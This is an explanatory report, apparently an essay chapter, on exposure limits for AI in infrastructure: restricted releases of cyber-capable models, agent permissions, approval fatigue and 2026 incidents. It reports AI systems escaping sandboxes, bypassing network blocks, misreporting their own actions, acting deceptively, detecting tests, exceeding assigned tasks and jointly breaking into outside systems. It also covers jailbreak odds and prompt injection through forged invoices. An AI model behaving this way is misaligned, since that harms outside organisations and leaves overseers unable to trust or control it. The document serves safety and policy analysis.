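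Some of the necessary records already exist in finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and consider whether they depend too much on any one of them. In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical. The Act sets no numerical cap on dependence, but the supervisors' work shows that a public authority can add up dependence across thousands of firms.

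The comparison with banks fails because a bank can't lose more on a simple loan than it has lent, whereas a faulty model can go on causing losses until somebody notices. A model that misreads one scan in fifty might do so for months, and spare capacity elsewhere doesn't help patients whose doctors don't know anything is wrong. The cap would therefore work best for outages.

The other weakness is that the bank rule limits each bank separately. A hundred banks could each lend €10 billion to the same company without any of them breaking it. A cap that limited each hospital to using one model for at most a quarter of its work could fail in the same way, because every hospital might choose the same model for the same quarter. For AI in infrastructure, the limit has to apply to the whole region or sector, and someone other than the individual operator has to track the total.

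### How these limits compare with an empty field

The limits on AI in infrastructure share the four properties of an empty field to different degrees:

| | Launch ban | Conditions on use | One-way connection | Cap on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without anyone acting | No, officers must obey it | No, staff must supervise the AI | Yes, against commands | Yes, once customers use different models |
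| Can be calculated in advance | There is no quantity to calculate | Poorly, because no test shows how often a new system will fail | Yes, for the links on the plan | Roughly, if suppliers disclose their models |
| Independent of the operator | No, each government polices itself | Partly, since an authority can fine a provider that assesses itself | Yes from the AI, but the owner installs it | Yes, if a supervisor does the counting |
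| Slow and visible to remove | A law is, a summit statement isn't | Partly, because changing the law is public but relaxing supervision isn't | Partly, because somebody has to replace hardware, but outsiders can't see it | Partly, because large customers take time to switch |

A one-way connection is the closest equivalent to the empty land around a hazardous plant. It works without the operators' attention, and it would hold even if the model were much more capable than its developer believed. Violations are harder to spot, though. A neighbour can see a new house beside a chemical plant, but only an inspector would notice that a contractor had fitted an ordinary cable next to the one-way link. The NRC inspects nuclear plants, but most waterworks have no comparable inspector, and their owners decide how strict the separation should be and whether to keep it.

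### What keeping AI out would cost

Critics of strict limits point out that AI in infrastructure can save money and prevent accidents. For example, a generator that fails without warning may cut off a hospital's power, and a model that predicts the fault a month ahead could prevent that.

The objection is much stronger against bans than against separation. A model that predicts when parts will fail has to receive data from the plant, but it doesn't have to send commands back, and a month is enough time for a person to read the forecast and order a part. A utility could put the model behind a one-way connection and keep nearly all the benefit. The same is true of demand forecasts and staff training.

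Some of the savings also reduce safety. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In the hospital calculation, losing those skills lowers the safe level of dependence from 333 patients to 200. A company that counts only the money saved will therefore overstate the benefit.

Separation has greater drawbacks where decisions have to be fast. When a large power station trips, the grid's frequency starts to fall immediately, and the response has to come within seconds. Suppliers already sell devices with models that predict such changes. An AI system that can only send advice through a one-way connection to a control room would be too late to help. The operator therefore has to choose between conventional automatic controls, which engineers understand well, and an AI controller limited to equipment too small to do serious damage. A 50-megawatt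 battery on a grid that can absorb a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts would be a reasonable place to try an AI controller, provided that the same model doesn't also run twenty more such batteries, because losing them all at once could exceed that limit.

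## Does restricting who gets a model limit the harm it can do?

Even if a waterworks runs no AI, someone elsewhere can use a model to break into its computers. Developers try to make this less likely by restricting who gets their most capable models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did this with models that are unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

Unlike a safety distance, which keeps potential victims away from the hazard, restricted access keeps potential attackers away from it. Anyone who has the model can still reach every computer on the internet. Restricting access therefore reduces the chance of an attack much more than the damage one attack could do.

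### From internal use to published weights

A developer can widen access in steps, and each step changes the exposure:

| Step | Who can use the model | What it adds to the exposure | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own agents | The company's network and whatever it connects to | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | The partners' systems, and accounts that hackers could steal | Yes |
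| Verified users | Anyone who passes the checks | Many more people, some of whom may have hidden their intentions | Yes, account by account |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Millions of people, with only the safeguards to stop misuse | Yes, but services may depend on the model by then |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | People who remove the safeguards | No |

In the middle three steps, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests and get answers back. This lets the developer watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, and a recall ordered by the European Commission would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

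Developers don't have to take the steps in order. A company that believes in open-weight models may go straight from internal use to publication.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it.

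Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to make public. The 12 launch partners include Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

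On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. Each had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thus gave the model first to organisations whose failure would harm the most people, which is close to how a planner thinks about societal risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also admitted.

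### One model, two sets of safeguards

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later, it released a model of the same class for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Anthropic restricted access by releasing one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the public version, automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, as "two configurations" of a single model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US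 organisations could get Mythos 5.1 at first.

The split gives the public most of the benefit, but it weakens the exposure limit. Most people could not use Mythos Preview at all, whereas every Fable customer uses a model that can do the dangerous work and is prevented from doing it only by filters. Anyone who can reliably bypass those filters effectively has access to Mythos.

The filters also hinder honest users, which puts pressure on Anthropic to narrow them. When it released version 5.2 in November, Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocked requests and said the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

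Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for fewer blocks in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks that the owner has authorised | Organisations | Up to 75 |
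| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual who applies for Defense Access shows an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team applicants need evidence such as professional certifications, and must attest to security measures, including background checks. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Approval normally covers only security work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic keeps most users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

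The user limits are binding. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under. The companies' safety frameworks contain no comparable limits. But each limit applies to a single organisation, and Anthropic has not published a limit on how many organisations it will admit.

### The limits on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity. The public would get Astra with strong safeguards, and a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted security work. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined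 to name them. OpenAI has not published the number of testers either. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

Wider access has come slowly. In November, according to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue users still had the same Astra safeguards as everyone else. Only members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, got a version that refuses less, and individuals cannot apply to join that tier. On 5 November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to give the rest access over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

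The harm the public version can do depends largely on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. But even a high refusal rate does not stop a persistent attacker, so it matters how many people can try.

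### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

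Releasing the model only to selected partners would not have solved this problem, because vetting screens out people with bad intentions, and this model could exceed its instructions while working for an honest user. OpenAI kept working on it and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, planned to find out what had caused the decline. The company's help page now lists a GPT-6.2 Astra on the same terms as Astra, so the cancellation seems only to have delayed the next version.

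### How much time restriction buys

No developer can keep a capability to itself for long, because others will build models that match it. Restricted release mainly gives defenders a head start.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that rivals match a capability after about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag for cyber tasks at four to seven months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like its Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start ends when the first company releases such a model without safeguards, most obviously by publishing its weights.

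Defenders need that time because somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still unrepaired after a year.

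Suppose that partners find a flaw as soon as they get a restricted model, and that the unrepaired share halves every 55 days once the fix is out. When a rival's unrestricted model arrives, the share of organisations still vulnerable is

S = 0.5^((L − F) / 55)

where L is the rival's lag and F is the time until the fix is out, both in days. With a lag of 120 days and a fix after 60, S = 0.5^(60/55), or 47%. Other assumptions give these results:

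| | Rival matches after 4 months | Rival matches after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix out after 60 days | 47% still vulnerable | 15% |
| Fix out after 120 days | 100% | 32% |
| Fix out after 60 days, installed twice as fast | 22% | 2% |

A four-month head start protects nobody from this flaw if the fix takes four months to write. Installing fixes twice as fast helps nearly as much as three more months of restriction. The true figures for a seven-month head start are probably worse, because under the formula only 1% of organisations are still vulnerable a year after the fix, whereas Verizon found 8%. A fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old software with the new.

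The number of flaws is another problem. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about two months. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a weaker public model, helped to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. At that pace, patching 10,000 would take 14 weeks, most of a four-month head start. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, also cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

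Each new model can also create more work for the people fixing flaws. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic through 2026 to remove flaws from its Firefox browser, and a Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler ones. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding them.

Extra time before release can therefore take the place of distance only if defenders have the staff to use it. The developer can delay its own release but has no control over when rivals release their models.

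### Theft and leaks

A thief can end the head start early, most easily by stealing a partner's account. This risk explains some of the stricter terms of access, such as the rule that the keys programs use to reach the model must be replaced at least every seven days. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, warn that unauthorised users could get into Mythos and cause a serious failure, even unintentionally. The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

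Competitors can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing the model itself, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts at it, according to CNA. Restricting access gives competitors fewer accounts for collecting answers, while a general release with filters provides millions.

Theft of the weights would be far worse. The thief could run the model on their own computers without any filters, and the developer could not cut off access or check what the thief was doing. For the people at risk, this would be much like the developer publishing the weights, except that the theft might go unnoticed. A developer that publishes by choice can warn defenders beforehand.

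### Exposure before any release

Restricting which customers get a model does not prevent harm it causes while only its developer has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

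Anthropic had similar trouble with early versions of Mythos Preview. One escaped from a restricted environment and then described its success on public websites, and another shut down more computing jobs than its user had asked it to. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour safety review before wider internal use by agents, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and the final model is much better. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before deployment cannot be the main safeguard, and developers should widen use in stages and keep monitoring the model.

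Newer models appear to behave better. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and the model could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reports. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

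People understand a model least when only its developer has it, and the developer's own network is usually connected to the outside world. An empty field around a reactor protects the neighbours during construction tests as well as after the reactor opens. Restricted release would give the same protection only if the developer limited its own use of a new model as strictly as its customers' use.

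### Does restricted access have the properties of distance?

People without an account cannot use a restricted model, even if nobody at the company is paying attention. In that respect the restriction is passive, like the empty land around a hazardous plant. Protection against misuse by people who do have access depends on filters working and staff responding to alerts.

The number of users is easy to calculate in advance. If 1,000 organisations each filled their 75 places in the Red Team tier, 75,000 people would have access, fewer than one for every 9,000 of the 700 million or more people who use leading AI systems each week. It is much harder to calculate what those 75,000 could do with the model. A developer also learns how long its lead was only after a rival has caught up.

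Restricted access scores worst on independence, because the developer both tests the model and chooses its users. Outside tests can produce different results. OpenAI found that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Mint reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a target without authorisation by tampering with software that others rely on. Both results may be correct, since the tests covered different situations, but a developer that relied only on its own tests would miss the institute's finding.

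A developer can quickly remove restrictions on who gets a model, as Anthropic did in June. The release was public, but there was no equivalent of the planning notice that lets a plant's neighbours object. A developer can also withdraw hosted access quickly. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month on the US government's orders, whereas France needed years to buy back homes beside its chemical plants. Developers cannot quickly withdraw weights they have published.

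### Who chooses the defenders?

Restricted release makes developers gatekeepers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that is refused access has to compete with firms that have it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its verification programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Fortune reports that OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

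According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers object that the limits leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A small hospital may be unable to get the best tool for checking its network, while the gang attacking it downloads an open-weight model. The objection becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones, because the restriction then stops fewer attackers while still keeping out as many defenders.

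The companies reply that releasing a model to everyone is worse. A general release of Mythos Preview in April would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, while many of the flaws it had found still had no fix. Many of the benefits also reach people without access. When a partner fixes a flaw in OpenBSD or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer.

Access has also become wider and cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did, based on the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI says it aims to reach "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use such abilities on a large scale.

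That answer works well for shared software but is poor on who should decide. A fix to OpenBSD doesn't help a hospital's own badly configured network. A British developer whose planning application fails can appeal to a government inspector, whereas an applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the ideal home for work like Project Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could set the admission criteria, hear appeals and publish how many organisations each company admits, and the companies could still check identities and monitor use.

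If rivals catch up within four to seven months, no company controls access to a given capability for long. But the same few companies are likely to build the next model too, and to decide who gets it first.

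## Can limits on an agent's permissions serve as its boundary?

Anyone who gets access to a model can run it as an agent, and then has to decide what the agent may do. In Apollo Research's terms, a connection to a company's bank is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may send at most €500 through that connection is a permission. Without the connection, the agent can't pay anybody, even if the rule allows it.

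A sandbox is a closed environment in which software runs. The program gets its own files and perhaps a few network connections, and the computer blocks access to everything else. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of Android phones, which use sandboxes to keep apps apart. A sandbox does for one program roughly what network zones do for a waterworks.

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out a rule for choosing permissions, the principle of least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under it, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. For example, an airline might let a booking clerk make and cancel reservations but not print the passenger list. The principle is an exposure limit, because its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

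Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted programs to start with no access, so that somebody has to justify each permission. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something useful, so a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent may read the ledger, which records what the company owes and has paid, and draft payments of any size for an accountant to send. It may also send payments itself, up to €500 each and €2,000 a day.

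Both limits are necessary. Without the daily limit, a faulty agent could send €500 a hundred times and lose €50,000. The limit on each payment means that a person sees large invoices, unless the agent splits them. The agent could pay a €3,000 invoice in six payments of €500, four today and two tomorrow. Developers can get past British planning thresholds by splitting projects in much the same way. A weekly limit for each supplier would make splitting invoices harder.

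With these limits, the agent can lose at most €2,000 a day through the payments it sends, and nobody has to estimate how often the model makes mistakes. The total loss also depends on how soon somebody notices. If the accountants compare payments with invoices once a month, a fault could cost 30 × €2,000 = €60,000, while a weekly check would cap the loss at €14,000.

The limits do not cover everything the agent can do. If it leaked the ledger, competitors could see what the company pays each supplier, and a limit in euros would not make the leak any smaller. The agent's drafts can also be for any amount, so the company relies on the accountant who reads them to catch a wrong draft for €40,000.

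### A thousand agents with the same fault

Suppose a software company sells this agent to 1,000 businesses, and an update makes every copy misread the same kind of invoice. Each business still loses at most €2,000 a day, but together they can lose €2 million.

The daily limit protects each business separately, so it works like a limit on individual risk, but societal risk still grows with every sale. With 10,000 customers, the worst day would cost €20 million, even though no customer had changed a setting.

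The total needs a cap as well. If each of the thousand agents normally sends €600 a day, together they send €600,000. A cap of €800,000 on the total would leave room for ordinary business and reduce the worst day's loss by 60%. But once faulty payments had used up the cap, every customer's genuine payments would have to wait.

Somebody also has to see the total across all the businesses. If the 1,000 businesses use 20 banks, each bank sees about 50 agents and a possible loss of €100,000, which may not look alarming. The software company could add up the payments, but its own update caused the fault. A payment network or a financial supervisor would be more independent.

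### Writing the list of permissions

Least privilege is easy to state, but somebody has to turn it into rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the task into five levels, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

| Level | What the company decides | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | The ledger and the payment system, but no web browser |
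| Step | Whether the current step needs the tool | Payment only after the invoice matches an order |
| Request | Who, what and how much | Existing suppliers, up to €500 |
| Data | How much the tool returns | One supplier's entries at a time |
| Delegation | What the agent can pass on | A helper that reads scanned invoices cannot pay them |

Strict rules will block genuine invoices that don't match an order. The paper recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent, the legitimate actions they refuse, and the delay and work they create for users. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard way to measure these effects.

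One idea is to give an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. Companies usually assign people permissions by role, because changing an accountant's access for every job would take too long. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. An agent checking last month's totals would then be unable to make payments. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found this feasible. The paper also argues that the protection should last as agents improve, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never received. That is true only if the agent can't find another credential elsewhere.

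Permissions chosen by reading the task can be wrong, because a task can be ambiguous and someone who tampers with the text may gain wider access. Agents are not reliable judges of the access they need either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

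Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking, instead of using separate tools. If the invoice agent worked through the bank's website with an accountant's login, a single permission to use the browser would cover everything the accountant could do there. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, current methods of fine-grained control are unsuitable for many such agents, and writing the right policy is an unsolved problem.

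### Learning from wrong answers

The military method mentioned earlier, *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, derives the list of permissions from a model's mistakes. In its example, an AI assistant at an American intelligence agency has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks it for a summary.

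Three of the question's four answers are wrong. In these, the assistant marks all the unmarked lines as top secret, marks them all as unclassified, or leaves them unmarked and uses them in the summary. In the correct answer, it leaves those lines out, suggests markings and tells the analyst that a person must review them.

The researchers list ten permissions behind the wrong answers. The agency can withdraw only two of them: editing the notes to add markings and summarising unmarked lines.

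The three researchers, one of them at Apollo Research, illustrate the method with this single question and report no results from models. They assume that the agency can enforce the restrictions. They acknowledge that benchmark questions can be unrealistic and that models may notice that they are being tested.

Withdrawing permissions also can't prevent a mistake that requires the same permissions as the correct action. Suppose an invoice arrives with new bank details for a known supplier. The mistake would be to update the details and pay, so the company can withdraw the permission to edit bank details. But paying a genuine invoice twice requires the same permission as paying it once, so the company has to rely instead on a cap, or on a check that the invoice is still unpaid.

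### Permissions that are risky together

A permission that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) criticises reviews that look at permissions one by one, because an agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access to it, or may influence other agents that have permissions it lacks. If the invoice agent could add companies to the list of approved suppliers, for example, it would affect payments far above its own €500 limit.

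Meta, the company behind Facebook, published a rule of thumb against risky combinations in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following:

- process input from sources that nobody has checked
- use sensitive systems or private data
- change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The invoice agent needs all three, because it reads documents that strangers can send, sees the ledger and makes payments. A forged invoice could contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

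The company could split the work between two agents. The first would read the invoices without access to the ledger or the bank, and pass on only the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The second would make the payments and never see the invoices. This removes most opportunities to slip instructions to the second agent. The first agent can still pass on a wrong amount, so the payment limits are still necessary.

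### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have also proposed levels of autonomy, somewhat like those for self-driving cars. A 2025 scheme from the University of Washington has five levels, named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An accountant who tells the agent to prepare a particular payment is an operator, one who signs off each payment is an approver, and one who only watches and can stop the agent is an observer. The invoice agent has an approver for payments above €500 and an observer for the rest.

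These levels help a company decide who is responsible for what, but they don't measure exposure. An unsupervised agent that can spend €20 a day is less dangerous than a supervised one that can spend €1 million, particularly if the supervisor isn't paying attention.

### How people grant permissions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

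Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a different kind of supervision rather than a loss of interest. Interrupting works well when someone can undo the mistake, as with a change to a file, but it is much less useful once a payment has left the bank.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. An Anthropic model made these classifications, and the company could not see everything its customers had built around the agents.

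Agents can also keep permissions they no longer need. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days but kept their access, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Some of these agents may run only once a quarter, and Arrakis has an interest in finding problems. Still, its chief executive offers a plausible explanation, which is that in most companies nobody is responsible for the agent, so nobody removes its access.

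### Approving without looking

Many companies rely on a person to approve risky actions, but an approval request is useful only if the person reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands.

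Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a programming task and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a normal request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

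If the accountant caught wrong drafts at the same rate, about six in seven would go through. Accountants may be more careful with real money than testers in an artificial environment, but the fall over time is worrying, because an accounts department handles invoices all day.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

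Anthropic's answer is a separate classifier that allows actions it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Adding a human reviewer behind it would have helped little, since the testers caught only six commands that it missed. This comparison comes from Anthropic, which is promoting its own product, but Apollo Research also tested the classifier. It missed 12% of Apollo's simulated attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

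The check is probably better than a tired person, but it misses the same things at every company that uses it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

An agent in a sandbox needs fewer approvals because it cannot take the dangerous actions there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new ability. That configuration is easier to justify for an agent that does the same job every day, like the invoice agent, than for one that helps a programmer with varied tasks.

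### NIST's standards

NIST began its work on agents' identities and permissions in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how they use agents and which standards they apply, and proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents.

Identity matters because agents often borrow a person's login. If the invoice agent uses the accountant's password, the bank can't tell which of them sent a payment, and a limit on the agent would have to apply to the accountant too. Fisher warned against this practice in *Back to the Future* (August 2026). He also warned that frequent approval requests lead people to approve by reflex, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. He describes an alternative, a "flight plan", in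 which a person approves the agent's range of action in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

NIST followed this in October with ten principles, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as calling for each agent to have its own identity, for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of actions that the agent can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle.

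*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agent developers tie permissions to the current task, that companies using agents require fresh authorisation for anything beyond it, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had gone beyond the limits of a test and reached other organisations' systems. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had got into three companies' systems during testing. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports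 that OpenAI apologised to Australia in September because its agents had accessed four government websites.

The broadest official finding came from India, where the cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that several AI developers had voluntarily reported such cases. Their agents had reached live systems at Indian organisations, read personal data and confidential records, and "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". None of the organisations had noticed. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that a senior official identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic and called the damage relatively limited.

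*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) puts the total at about 30 disclosed cases from four developers by early December, about half of which affected outsiders. Parnes is an executive at a security company and did part of the count himself.

The US guide *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if a forged invoice tricks the agent into paying, the event is not primarily a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. The company loses the same €2,000 either way, and the payment limit protects it in both cases.

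The incidents were serious failures of the limits the developers had set. The Hugging Face case also supports having a total cap, because more than half of the agents did the same wrong thing at once. A risk estimate that assumed the 1,200 agents would fail independently would have been badly wrong.

But the cases come from research and testing, where developers give their most capable models long and difficult tasks, including hacking exercises. An invoice agent has a narrower job and usually runs on a less capable model. Nobody counts the sandboxes that contained their agents, so the failure rate can't be estimated from the 30 disclosed cases.

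### Was it only poor configuration?

One reply is that the boundaries failed because people had set them up badly. Parnes reports that Anthropic attributes its incidents to operational failures. In India, according to iAfrica, the agents appear to have used access that organisations had left exposed, without hacking. On this view, the incidents are not an argument against permissions.

The reply is largely right about India, and it is consistent with how people judge safety distances. Planners at Toulouse and Buncefield got the distances wrong, and the lesson was to calculate them better. The reply is less convincing for Hugging Face, where the agents did more than use access that somebody had left open.

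Misconfiguration is also normal, and a boundary has to hold despite it. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies recommend least privilege and strict lists of permitted network connections, and want leaders to assess the risks before a training run or test starts.

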